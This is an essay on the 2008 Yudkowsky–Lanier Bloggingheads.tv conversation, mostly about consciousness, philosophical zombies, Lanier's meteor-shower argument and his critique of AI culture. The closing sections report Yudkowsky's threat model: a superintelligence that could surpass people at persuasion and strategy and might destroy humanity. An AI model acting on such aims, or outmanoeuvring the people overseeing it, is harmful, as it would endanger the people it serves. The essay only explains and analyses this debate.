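# The 2008 Bloggingheads.tv conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jaron Lanier on artificial intelligence

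## The conversation, the two speakers and the ideas they assumed

On 1 November 2008 Bloggingheads.tv published a video in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jaron Lanier talked about artificial intelligence for 84 minutes and 43 seconds. Yudkowsky was an AI theorist who expected people to build machines smarter than themselves and worried about what those machines would do. Lanier was a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer who had spent years criticising people with views like Yudkowsky's. They disagreed about whether anyone can explain consciousness and whether AI is a technology or a belief system. They therefore also disagreed about whether smarter-than-human machines deserve serious thought, and neither seems to have changed the other's mind.

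The date comes from Yudkowsky, who announced the video that day on the blog Overcoming Bias under the heading "BHTV: Jaron Lanier and Yudkowsky". Bloggingheads.tv ran a science episode every Saturday under the name Science Saturday, so this episode very probably carried that label, but any subtitle is less certain. The running time and list of topics come from *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), a blog post that linked to the video the next day. The first topics listed are whether people are machines, whether machines can be people, the point of trying to explain consciousness, and whether there is anything but quarks. Next are Lanier's attack on the modern IQ test, Yudkowsky's defence of the "ideology" of AI research, and Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Office, as a "pure expression of AI culture".

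That list includes neither smarter-than-human machines nor a date for their arrival. The blogger introduced the video as a discussion of when AI is likely to come, and allowed that Yudkowsky might be "wildly optimistic" about the timescale, but this is weak evidence that Yudkowsky gave a date. Most of the post is an older column about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did give dates (human-level AI by 2030, vastly superior machines by 2045), and the blogger may have confused the two men's views, as Yudkowsky's previous interviewer on the site had done.

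### A phone call with two cameras

The conversation came three years to the day after the writer Robert Wright and the journalist Mickey Kaus started Bloggingheads.tv on 1 November 2005. By late 2007 the site held hundreds of "diavlogs", its word (from "dialog" and "vlog") for recorded split-screen conversations between two people. According to the Brown Daily Herald's *Econ prof Loury takes on the blogosphere* (2007), the site's operators picked two speakers, who agreed on topics between themselves and then talked by telephone while each recorded his own video. "We don't do much in the way of controlling content," Wright told the paper. Most conversations lasted about an hour, but Lanier and Yudkowsky's ran well over that.

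Bloggingheads conversations looked more intimate than they were. Zimmer (2007), in *From blogger to blogginghead*, described two heads staring out of the screen at the viewer, but each speaker was looking into a computer camera with a phone to his ear, and the two usually could not see each other. There was no moderator, and it is hard to interrupt a long answer politely over the phone.

Yudkowsky wrote in his announcement that the episode had turned out to be more an interview of Lanier than a dialogue, and that he had been "a little too reluctant to interrupt". He added that viewers would at least see "the probes I use" and Lanier's replies. One viewer remembered an early probe in which Yudkowsky asked Lanier whether he could name a belief that he held but that was untrue. The question tests whether someone separates believing a thing from thinking it true. A person who answers yes is using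 "belief" for something other than his best guess about the world, and Yudkowsky would presumably want to know what he means by it.

Yudkowsky is not a neutral witness, since he explained on the day of release why he had not said more, but at least one viewer agreed with him that the talk was spent mostly on Lanier's ideas. If they are right, the video is a better source for Lanier's views than for Yudkowsky's, and Yudkowsky's side of several disputes has to come largely from his writing.

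### The two men in 2008

Yudkowsky was 29 and a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he had co-founded, which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He had never attended college. A short biography at PIRSA, the online archive of talks at Canada's Perimeter Institute, describes him as an AI theorist who also writes on human rationality, and lists him as a founding director of the World Transhumanist Association, which supports using technology to enhance human abilities.

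Most of Yudkowsky's readers knew him from the blog *Overcoming Bias*. nameandnature (2008), a blogger who had been working through the archives that October, introduced it as the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, meant to help people notice and work around cognitive biases, the systematic mistakes that human minds tend to make. According to the Alignment Forum's reference entry on *Overcoming Bias*, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts until Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, in 2009. In November 2008 alone, Yudkowsky posted more than thirty times. A regular reader who watched the diavlog said that particular posts answered almost every claim Lanier made. Viewers who came from Bloggingheads.tv lacked that background and must have understood the conversation rather differently.

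Lanier was 48 and had the longer career. In *Jaron Lanier*, the introduction to a podcast interview, Socrates (2011) calls him the father of virtual reality technology and one of the better-known critics of Kurzweil, and adds that he is neither a technophobe nor a Luddite. Lanier had worked on the connections between computing and medicine, physics and neuroscience. By 2008 he was also working with Microsoft, which made Clippy, the product he mocked in the conversation as an emblem of AI culture.

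Lanier had been arguing with believers in AI since the 1990s, and he had set out his case most fully in "One Half a Manifesto", which Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, dates to November 2000. On the day the diavlog appeared, Edge's *Man Versus Machine* (2008) quoted him against the "cybernetic totalists", his name for people who treat everything, themselves included, as information processing. Both men had defended their positions in print for years, and according to one viewer, Lanier remarked that he had been having this discussion for decades.

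Yudkowsky had appeared on the site once before, earlier in 2008, with the science writer John Horgan. Horgan later admitted in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the conversation "didn't go well" because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. Yudkowsky spoke with Lanier next, then in December with Aubrey de Grey, who studies how to reverse ageing, and after that with Will Wilkinson, who had his own show on the site.

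Yudkowsky remembered being too polite to Lanier, but at least one person remembered him as aggressive. A commenter under *BHTV Yudkowsky Wilkinson*, the post that announced the Wilkinson episode, urged him to treat future guests as he had treated "that AI researcher with the dreads", plainly Lanier, and not to be deferential, as he had been with de Grey.

Yudkowsky's later partners were closer to him in outlook, or at least in vocabulary. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson spent most of his episode on the Singularity and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* he apologised in case the two had agreed too much. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in *My bloggingheads conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009) that his conversation was fun and that he hoped to do another. The episode most like Lanier's came in 2010, when the philosopher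 Massimo Pigliucci argued with Yudkowsky about whether a computer could be intelligent. By one listener's account, Pigliucci quickly moved the discussion from intelligence to consciousness.

### The ideas they took for granted

Both men used a vocabulary that covers several ideas. A person can accept some of them and reject the rest, though a newcomer could easily mistake them for a single doctrine.

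A *superintelligence* is a mind much more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess is not a superintelligence if it can do nothing else, but it would be if it could also outdo the best chemists, negotiators and novelists.

The *Singularity* is the point at which someone creates smarter-than-human intelligence and the future becomes hard to predict. The blogger who linked to the video made the usual comparison to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer cannot see. But some writers use the word to mean little more than technology advancing faster and faster, and Yudkowsky gave three separate definitions at the start of his 2010 conversation with Pigliucci. He later told Horgan that it had become a "suitcase word" with incompatible meanings, and that he had stopped using it.

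Yudkowsky's own version rested on the *intelligence explosion*, a term he credits to the mathematician I. J. Good for a feedback loop in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it. In the interview with Horgan, he imagined an AI that makes an improvement of a certain size and is then able to find another *k* times as large. If *k* stays at 1.5, the tenth improvement is about 38 times the size of the first, and the improvements keep growing. If *k* stays at 0.5, all the improvements together never reach twice the size of the first, an outcome Yudkowsky calls a fizzle. Nobody had measured *k* in 2008. The condition also gives no dates, which is one reason he rejected Kurzweil's habit of predicting when AI would arrive by extending graphs of computer hardware.

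The argument over *reductionism* is much older. Reductionism is the view that complex things consist of simpler parts that follow physical law, and that those parts in principle explain them. For example, the temperature of a gas is a matter of how fast its molecules are moving, so a complete description of their motion would include every fact about the gas's heat. Temperature is still real on this view. The question in the topic list about whether there is anything but quarks refers to reductionism.

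Reductionism is hardest to defend for subjective experience, which is what it is like to see, feel or think, as opposed to the brain activity and behaviour that other people can measure. Philosophers illustrate the problem with the *philosophical zombie*, an imagined being physically identical to a person but without any experience. A zombie pricked with a pin would yelp, pull its arm away and complain afterwards, but it would feel no pain. If such a being is even possible, then a complete physical description of a person leaves something out, and reductionism fails for minds. A consistent reductionist therefore has to say that zombies are impossible and that an exact physical copy of a person in pain would also feel the pain.

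Lanier also used the word as a joke. In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, he wrote that real zombies live among us, but that we can detect them only if they are philosophers, because only their philosophy gives them away. His main example was Daniel Dennett, who holds that experience is nothing more than the workings of the brain. When Yudkowsky asked his readers in *With whom shall I diavlog?* whom they would like to see him talk to, one suggested Dennett.

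Intelligence can exist without experience, a distinction that is easy to miss when a conversation covers both. The definition of an intelligence explosion does not require the machine to feel anything, and a superintelligence with no inner life could still design better chips or a weapon. Someone might therefore agree with Lanier about consciousness and still share Yudkowsky's worries about smart machines, while a reductionist might think such machines are centuries away. Yudkowsky billed the episode as "Reductionism, zombies, and questions that you're not allowed to answer", which emphasizes the philosophy of mind and does not mention machines.

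### What survives of the conversation

Two volunteers, Ethan Dickinson and Patrick Stevens, transcribed the argument with Pigliucci, and MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) announced the result. Searches have found neither a full transcript nor captions for the Lanier episode. Wright announced the end of Bloggingheads.tv in April 2022, but the site stayed online, and its pages for old episodes can show when they were taped and posted. Bloggingheads.tv's *Science Saturday* (2010), for instance, records that Horgan and a colleague taped their conversation on a Friday and that it went up the next day, with an audio file to download. If the site kept a similar timetable in 2008, Lanier and Yudkowsky spoke at the very end of October, a few days before Barack Obama's election and during a financial crisis. That would fit viewers' reports that Lanier brought up both.

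A transcribed excerpt starts at around 26:01, and that part of the conversation can be quoted safely. The evidence for the remaining hour or so is the topic list, Yudkowsky's short note and about sixty comments beneath it. A few commenters give times. One links to the passage from 19:30 to 20:48 as the place where Lanier refuses to argue about what justifies a belief. Another says that at about 29 minutes Lanier denies a statement he had just made.

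The viewers' comments are useful but can be unreliable. One viewer was puzzled that Yudkowsky, two minutes in, seemed to doubt that the human brain had evolved. Another explained that the question was whether the brain thinks by a process like evolution, producing many ideas and discarding the bad ones, and that Yudkowsky had said it works differently. A third thought Lanier was laughing at the look on Yudkowsky's face, but Lanier could not have seen it if the two men recorded in the site's usual way.

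## Whether consciousness can be explained

The surviving excerpt lasts about three minutes, and Yudkowsky and Lanier spend nearly all of it on whether consciousness can be explained. It comes from *It's like poetry, they rhyme*, an essay that compares their conversation with a 2021 dispute between two younger writers, Glen Weyl and Scott Alexander. Lanier keeps saying that he doesn't know what consciousness is, but he also says that empirical study can't reach it. Yudkowsky asks how he can say both.

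### Three minutes from 26:01

Lanier begins by picturing an unbounded continuum of numbers and one point separate from it. The continuum stands for everything people can study empirically, including brains. The isolated point is experience, which he calls an "epistemological channel", meaning a way of knowing about things rather than one more thing to know about. Moving along the continuum never leads to the isolated point, so in this picture more neuroscience of the usual kind wouldn't help explain experience. This is a stronger claim than that consciousness is difficult to explain.

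Yudkowsky interrupts to ask whether Lanier would gain or lose something if a "super Dennett", or if he prefers a "super Lanier", explained consciousness to him tomorrow. Someone who just doesn't know how magnets work gains from an explanation, so a person who expects to lose by one presumably values the mystery. Lanier won't choose, and calls the whole construction absurd. He could have answered, though, because in his zombie essay he had imagined a future in which neuroscience was complete and a device let him trigger any pattern of firing in his own brain, and he wrote that he wanted such a device.

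Yudkowsky then asks whether Lanier is ignorant of how consciousness works or is claiming something else. "I don't think consciousness works," Lanier replies. He means that it isn't a machine, so that asking how it works is already a mistake. Then he softens this: to be precise, he doesn't know what it is. He does know how plenty of other things work, and he mentions his models of parts of the brain and his software that recognises faces better than he can. (He has prosopagnosia, a difficulty in recognising faces, so this is a lower bar than it sounds.)

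Yudkowsky asks Lanier where he gets the confidence that nobody can explain consciousness to him if he doesn't know how it works. Yudkowsky says that would be "positive knowledge" of a rather deep kind. Lanier laughs and says it is like talking to a fundamentalist, because he is the one admitting that he doesn't know while Yudkowsky claims to know. Yudkowsky replies that not knowing and being willing to find out is science, but "I don't know and you're not allowed to explain it to me" is religion.

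Lanier protests, "But that wasn't my statement," which led one viewer to accuse him of denying what he had just said. The viewer was partly right, because Lanier had called the idea of an explanation absurd, though he hadn't forbidden anyone to explain anything. In restating his view, Lanier replaces the appeal to ignorance with a reason: the possibility of having experiences is separate from the phenomena that people experience, so methods that suit the phenomena don't suit the experiencing.

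Yudkowsky is right on the narrow point that "nobody can explain this" doesn't follow from "I don't know what this is". But people can be sure of some things about a subject they don't understand. A reader who has no idea what a poem means can still be sure that weighing the paper won't tell him. So whether Lanier's confidence is reasonable depends on the last reason he gave.

### Why experience survives being an illusion

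Lanier offered one argument for putting experience in a class of its own. He told Yudkowsky that consciousness is "the only thing that isn't reduced if it were an illusion". He put this more clearly in *Jaron's World*, his column for *Discover* magazine, where he wrote that consciousness is the only thing that is "just as real if it's an illusion".

A driver who sees a mirage is wrong that there is water on the road, but still had the experience of seeing water, and discovering the mistake doesn't change that. An illusion is a gap between how things seem and how they are. Someone who says that experience itself is an illusion therefore has to say that things only seem to seem some way, which already concedes that there is seeming. This is a good argument against denying that experience exists, which is what Lanier took Dennett to be doing.

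Lanier's argument is much weaker against Yudkowsky, who never denied that people have experiences. Yudkowsky's view was that experience is real and happens inside ordinary physics. Lanier used "reduced" to mean "made less", but a reductionist uses it to mean "explained", and thinks experience, like temperature, is no less real for being explained. The argument shows that there is something to explain, but not whether anyone can explain it.

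Lanier's full position is also more favourable to neuroscience than his remarks in the video suggested. In the zombie essay he expected a "complete correlation" between the state of his brain and the content of his experience, and saw no barrier to studying thought and behaviour in detail. Brain research might then produce "a perfect theory of what is experienced, but not of experience itself". He accepted the label of dualist for this view and defined his dualism by two channels of knowledge, the empirical and the subjective, which correspond to the continuum and the isolated point. So if Yudkowsky's visitor came with a full account of which brain states go with which experiences, Lanier would accept it but say that she had not explained experience itself.

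### The meteor shower

In the mid-1990s, Lanier had also argued against the main rival account. Many people who think minds are machines hold that running the right program is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. Lanier tried to show that this would make consciousness absurdly easy to come by.

Lanier starts from the familiar thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts, then move the whole network into software. His opponents say that nothing fundamental has changed, and that any computer would do, even one built from Lego. Lanier then imagines measuring a meteor shower. The measurements are a string of numbers, and so is a program in the form that a computer runs. What a string of numbers does depends on the computer that reads it, so one possible computer would run the meteor data as tax software and another as a calculator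 of racetrack odds. Other possible computers would run it as a program equivalent to your brain, and Lanier asks whether the meteor shower is therefore conscious.

As a simpler case, suppose a program switches a lamp between on and off at every tick unless someone is holding down a button. Three meteors pass at 41, 17 and 63 kilometres per second, and a lookup table translates 41 as "on", 17 as "off" and 63 as "on". According to that table, the meteor shower has run the lamp program for three ticks. With a different table, the same meteors would have run a different program. A brain needs an enormously longer table, but the principle is the same.

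The obvious objection is that the lookup table contains all the information about the brain. Lanier admitted in a footnote that using one "feels like cheating", and proposed searching through possible computers until one fits, without building in any knowledge of the brain. This doesn't help much. In the *Discover* version, which uses a hailstorm and a shop that stocks every possible computer, the shopper finds the right machine by comparing each candidate with a working copy of his brain, so the search now supplies the information that was in the table.

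Lanier then considers the objection that the data need a real computer to read them. He imagines finding a computer, Ralph, that reads the meteor data as a set of brains plus a copy of Ralph, called Fred. Switching Ralph off makes no difference to the meteors. If the brains were in the data all along, he argues, Ralph adds nothing, and if they weren't, it is hard to say what a machine adds by reading numbers that are already there. He concludes that being a computer isn't a physical property, and that to a Martian a Macintosh would be the same sort of thing as a rock. In his view, computation can't be what produces experience, because an object counts as a computer only when people who already have experiences pick it out as one.

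The best-known reply comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who was answering Hilary Putnam. Putnam had argued that a rock goes through the states of every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) objected that Putnam had matched the rock to only one run of the machine. To implement a program, an object must also be one that *would* have followed the rules in situations that never came up. The lamp program has four rules, one for each combination of on or off with button held or not held, and the meteors matched two of them. If someone had held the button after the first tick, the lamp would have stayed on, but the second meteor would still have passed at 17 kilometres per second, which counts as "off" in the table. The shower resembles a recording of the lamp.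 Chalmers made the same comparison with a videotape of his life, which would go through the right sequence without being able to respond to anything.

Lanier had anticipated a similar objection, that a real computer doesn't have to know in advance what it will do. He mocked opponents who raised it for crediting deterministic machines with "a mystical kind of free will". His reply misses Chalmers's point. A thermostat would have turned the heating on if the room had been colder, and this is a physical fact about the thermostat that doesn't require free will.

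Lanier's better defence is his suggestion to widen the search until the data also cover the brain's surroundings, and even a whole lifetime, which leaves no outside inputs. Chalmers himself had found that his first reply is weak in such cases. Even by his stricter test, any object that contains a clock and a dial (a part with many settings that stays where it is set) implements *every* automaton without inputs. Adding inputs isn't enough to fix this, because an object that merely records its inputs can count as implementing any automaton with the same outward behaviour.

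His solution was to require that each part of the program's state match a separate part of the object, and that those parts influence each other as the program specifies. For example, if one neuron had been quiet, another would have been quiet too. False matches are still possible in principle, but the object has to grow at every step. An object imitating a program with just three parts would triple in size each time, which no meteor shower will do. After 100 steps, it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size.

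Not everyone accepts that unused possibilities can matter to experience. Chalmers himself mentions a worry from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Suppose part of a brain will be idle for the next minute, and someone jams it so that it couldn't respond if needed. Nothing that actually happens in that minute changes, so it is odd to say that the person's experience changes or stops. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop replied to Chalmers without trying to defend Putnam's claim about every object and every automaton.

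Chalmers's reply seems enough to defend the view that computation is an objective property of things, which Lanier most wanted to deny, but it doesn't show that computation produces experience. Chalmers called his result the easy half of the story, and he is the most prominent defender of the possibility of zombies. So one can reject the meteor argument and still agree with Lanier that a physical account of the brain leaves experience out.

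### Mystery and the talking zombie

Yudkowsky's case starts from the history of biology. Nineteenth-century vitalists thought that living matter contained a special force, the *élan vital*, and used it to explain why a hand moves and clay doesn't. In an essay on *Overcoming Bias*, Yudkowsky complained that this explained nothing, because the same answer fitted any observation. Nobody could use it to predict whether a moving hand gives off heat or absorbs it. He thought the vitalists' worse mistake was taking pride in the mystery. Lord Kelvin wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond" any scientific inquiry so far.

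Yudkowsky concluded from this that ignorance is a fact about the person who is ignorant. If a man can't find his keys, they are still in a definite place. By the same reasoning, if consciousness baffles Lanier, that is a fact about him rather than about consciousness. The "super Dennett" question and Yudkowsky's remark about religion both relied on this principle, though the remark must have sounded like a plain insult to anyone who hadn't read the essay.

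Readers objected that Yudkowsky was being unfair to the vitalists, who had few facts and made some testable predictions. A bigger problem with using them against Lanier is that the puzzle about life concerned what bodies do, such as growing, moving and healing. Once chemistry explains all that, a vital force has nothing left to explain. Lanier grants from the start that everything brains do can be explained, and says he is interested in what remains. Past successes in explaining behaviour are only weak evidence about whether that remainder can be explained.

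Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Zombies! Zombies?* makes a second argument, which doesn't rely on the record. It begins with the intuition that makes zombies seem possible, that consciousness is a passive listener that hears thoughts go by like speech. A zombie would have the speech but no listener. But if you close your eyes, notice that you are aware, and say "I am aware that I am aware," your lips move. So the listener apparently did something, and whatever produced the sentence detected it.

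If a philosopher writes a paper about the redness of red, his zombie twin types the same paper. Every physical cause of the twin's typing, from his brain through his nerves and muscles to his fingers, is also present in the philosopher. If those causes are enough for the twin, they are enough for the philosopher, and his experience played no part in producing his paper about it. The view that experience exists but has no effects on the physical world is called *epiphenomenalism*. Yudkowsky found it incredible. It makes the paper true by luck, since the same process would have produced it in a world where it was false. He thought even a soul that pushes atoms around was a more reasonable theory, because then people would at least be talking about consciousness *because of* consciousness.

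Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky attacks by name in the essay, replied in a comment that Yudkowsky had chosen the easier position to argue against. Chalmers believed that zombies are possible, but he did not believe that experience has no effects, and he thought the argument did not work against other versions of his view.

Lanier has less room to manoeuvre. He wrote that physics alone can account for all the activity of our brains, barring "something really weird and mystical", and he was pleased that his dualism left the empirical world alone. But then physics alone also accounts for Lanier's essay, including the sentences in which he reports having experiences. His one unusual way out is to say that essays, like computers, exist only for beings with experiences, so a world of zombies wouldn't contain any. Even so, the ink would be in the same places. (His joke that only a zombie's philosophy gives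 it away works better than his theory here. If zombies write different philosophy, experience must affect what people write.)

The claim that a zombie would talk about experience for *no* reason is probably too strong. *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines beings without experience and asks what they would say about seeing a rose. They couldn't explain how their eyes work, since most people can't. The part of the brain that produces speech receives a finished picture, detailed enough to draw from, in which each patch of colour is recognisable at once and without calculation. If asked how it knew the rose was red, such a being might well say that it just had an immediate, indescribable sense of red. Its talk of experience would then have an ordinary reason. The coincidence that bothered Yudkowsky remains, because people would have experiences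 and, for unrelated reasons, say that they do. As the essay points out, the argument may most help those who call consciousness an illusion. They would still have to answer Lanier's point about the mirage.

### North Dakota and the sum of three primes

The most careful defence of Lanier came from a commenter called Yvain, under Yudkowsky's announcement of the video. Yvain responded to Lanier's remark that consciousness isn't a phenomenon by comparing two claims. The first is a form of Goldbach's conjecture, that every whole number above five is the sum of three primes, as 20 is the sum of 2, 7 and 11. Nobody had proved it, but the evidence was strong, so someone who fails to split 20,145 into three primes should conclude that he hasn't looked hard enough. The second claim is that North Dakota isn't the sum of three primes. Evidence about numbers and skill at arithmetic are irrelevant to this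 claim, because North Dakota isn't a number.

Yvain said that science has explained so many objects that it will probably explain ball lightning too. But on this argument, consciousness is what perceives objects and isn't an object itself, so applying the same reasoning to it is a category error. Yvain was sure the argument was coherent, but not that it was right.

It does answer the question Yudkowsky asked in the video. Lanier could be confident because he sees what kind of thing consciousness is, which a person may know without knowing much else about it. If so, the charge that he was turning ignorance into knowledge fails.

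The North Dakota comparison doesn't show that Lanier was right. People can tell that North Dakota isn't a number because they know roughly what states and numbers are, but Lanier had just said that he didn't know what consciousness is. Kelvin was equally sure of his categories when he wrote that the effects of life were "infinitely different" from anything atoms could produce by chance. Also, an event in the brain causes people to say that they are conscious, whereas North Dakota plays no part in arithmetic. Yvain's argument puts the burden of proof on those who claim that experience belongs in a category of its own. Lanier supports that claim mostly with the argument from illusion, which is not enough to establish it.

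### Two theories and 256 volunteers

In the *Discover* column, Lanier went further than he did with Yudkowsky and wrote that you can't "reason about consciousness or perform experiments". Neuroscientists have since performed large experiments on consciousness. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) reports a test of two leading theories against each other, in which supporters of both agreed in advance on what would count as failure. Chalmers was a co-author.

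According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this. The theory predicted a short burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appears and another when it vanishes. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain. It predicted that areas there would stay synchronized for as long as the person sees the picture.

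The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, while watching for a few targets. Researchers scanned 120 of them with fMRI, measured the magnetic fields produced by the brains of another 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients. People with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. They tuned their methods on a third of the sample and ran the real test on the rest.

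Software trained on the electrode recordings could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using signals from the back of the brain, for about as long as the picture lasted. Its accuracy was only about 70% using signals from the prefrontal cortex, where guessing would give 50%, and this lasted only a few tenths of a second. The direction a face was pointing hardly showed up in the prefrontal cortex, though the participants could plainly see it, and the second burst was generally missing. These results count against the workspace theory. Integrated information theory better predicted where the information would be, but the lasting synchrony it predicted didn't appear.

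Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, note that the consortium declined to name a winner, and argue that such tests have trouble separating theories because several make the same predictions about the same brain areas. They also doubt that any measurement could establish a kind of consciousness separate from what a person can access and report, and they take this as a reason to distrust the distinction between the two. Lanier would agree about the measurement, but he sees the problem as a reason to distrust measuring instead.

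The experiment counts against Lanier's sentence in *Discover*, at least taken literally, since two theories of consciousness yielded risky predictions, some of which failed. It doesn't contradict his considered position, because every participant saw the pictures clearly and the researchers were tracking what people experienced and for how long, which he had always said science could do. The experiment also doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's expectation that consciousness will be explained, though supporters of both theories agreed beforehand on what would prove them wrong, as he thought people should.

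Lanier complained that there is "no marker of consciousness but consciousness itself", and his doubts have more force when the subjects aren't human. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice. A person can report seeing a face, but a mouse can't, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand which behaviour to count as a sign of experience.

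## Whether AI is a technology or a belief system, and whether superintelligence is a serious prospect

Lanier also had a complaint about AI that doesn't depend on consciousness. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) called AI "a belief system instead of a technology" and blamed that belief for bad software that people already had to use. Judging by the topic list, he repeated much of this argument in the diavlog, with Clippy as his example. If Yudkowsky was right that smarter-than-human machines might wipe out humanity, that risk mattered far more than bad software.

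### Six beliefs and a credit rating

Lanier broke cybernetic totalism down into six beliefs. The first three are that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are only such patterns, and that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. The fourth is that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture. The fifth is that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power per dollar, will improve the quality of software as well as the speed of hardware. The last and most dramatic is that computers will soon overwhelm people and remake life and matter, perhaps around 2020.

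It is hard to find anyone who held all six beliefs. Lanier thought that Dennett and the biologist Richard Dawkins had stated the outlook behind the sixth most sharply, but he admitted he had no idea whether they accepted the belief itself. Yudkowsky doesn't fit well either, since he insisted that intelligence works differently from natural selection.

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought a machine that fooled the judge had reached the human level, but Lanier replied that the judge may have sunk to the machine's. He wrote that Americans borrowed money they didn't need because simple credit-rating programs gave them higher scores for it, and that lenders kept trusting the ratings even during a wave of bankruptcies in prosperous times. In his view, the programs looked clever because people had arranged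 their finances to suit them.

Lanier's explanation accounts for some apparent intelligence, but only where people can adjust to the program. A borrower can take out a pointless loan to meet a program's criteria, but nobody can make a weak chess program beat grandmasters by adjusting to it, unless the grandmasters lose on purpose. One can therefore often test his explanation by watching how a program performs when the people around it have no reason to help. He went too far when he wrote that there is "no epistemological difference" between AI and the acceptance of badly designed software.

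### Clippy and the three-digit IQ

Lanier called his main objection to AI "pragmatic". He thought people who expect software to become a mind forgive its present faults. In the manifesto, he complained about features in Microsoft Word and PowerPoint that guessed what the user had meant to type. He wrote that almost everyone he asked hated them, and that he had never met a Microsoft engineer who could switch them off completely on his computer. Clippy, Microsoft's animated assistant, also guessed what users wanted. Designers who think of a program as a young assistant rather than a tool will probably let it guess and hope it improves, instead of letting the user choose.

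That plausibly explains Clippy, but Lanier's evidence is weak. He never compared software written by believers in AI with software written by others. He also listed other causes of bad software, such as rushed programmers and old code that nobody dares replace, which would cause problems even if no programmer had ever heard of AI. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) answered the manifesto by pointing to complicated programs that rarely fail, such as those that land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care.

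Lanier's attack on IQ tests is known only from the topic list and viewers' remarks. He apparently objected that a three-digit score suggests more precision than the test has. One viewer replied that rounding the score only loses data. Suppose a test typically misses a person's true score by 3 points. Rounding to the nearest ten typically adds an error of about 2.9 points, which brings the combined error to about 4.2. The viewer was right about the statistics, though Lanier may have been thinking of the employer or teacher who treats the gap between 113 and 116 as meaningful. Printing the margin of error would help that reader without discarding data.

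Yudkowsky's argument didn't depend on IQ tests. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2006) warned readers not to confuse what the tests measure with intelligence in general. The tests pick up small differences among people, "millimeter height differences among a species of giants", while he was concerned with the difference between people and mice.

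### Who writes the first program

Lanier asked how anyone would start an intelligence explosion. Somebody would have to write the initial software, and he wrote that humans had given "absolutely no evidence" that they could. He accused believers of relying instead on faster hardware and the hope that software would evolve by itself.

Lanier's best argument against superintelligence does not involve consciousness and rests on the difference between ideal computers and real ones. His old laptop took an hour to index his files for searching, while his much faster new one had to run overnight. One reason is that doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. If the work grows with the square of the data, ten times the data means a hundred times the work, so a machine ten times as fast takes ten times as long.

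Lanier also doubted that a program could rewrite itself from the top down, as would happen if a neural network running on Linux grew so large that it had an insight and redesigned Linux. He said that in every case he knew of, the parts of a system that change quickly can't change very much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would need a very long time to evolve into owls.

Kurzweil granted that software improves more slowly than hardware. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled every year. Over twelve years, productivity would grow fourfold and computing power per dollar 4,096-fold, so Lanier was right about the gap. But Kurzweil argued that software was still improving. A speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000 in 1985, and by 2001 a far more accurate one with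 100,000 words cost $50.

Kurzweil argued that engineers could write the first program by copying the brain. Lloyd Watts had already built working models of more than a dozen brain regions that process sound, and a speech recogniser that used them could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. He also argued that the starting program needn't be enormous, because the human genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. The genome's small size is less encouraging than it sounds, since a genome makes a brain only with the help of a living cell, a body and years of upbringing.

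Kurzweil attributed Lanier's doubts to "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people absorbed in today's difficulties to miss the long-term trend. His example was the biochemists who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and didn't believe anyone could finish it in fifteen years. The warning is fair, but Kurzweil chose a case in which the pessimists were wrong. Lanier objected in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) that such trends may be a game of connect-the-dots with arbitrarily chosen milestones.

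Even if Lanier won all of these exchanges, he would have shown only that superintelligence was unlikely to come soon. His forecast depended on the last half-century of software being a good guide to the next.

### A danger without an inner life

*It's like poetry, they rhyme* paraphrases Yudkowsky as saying, at around 49:09 in the video, that people want AI to do things like cure AIDS and solve ageing, but that making sure it doesn't destroy humanity matters more. The chapter gives the full argument.

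Yudkowsky wrote that people who say intelligence is no match for guns or money overlook that intelligence produced both. Humans started without impressive claws, teeth or armour, and nothing about them would have suggested that they would one day drive tanks. He thought that the whole range from the village idiot to Einstein was a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human, so a machine well beyond that dot might be better than any person at persuasion or long-term strategy, not just at chess.

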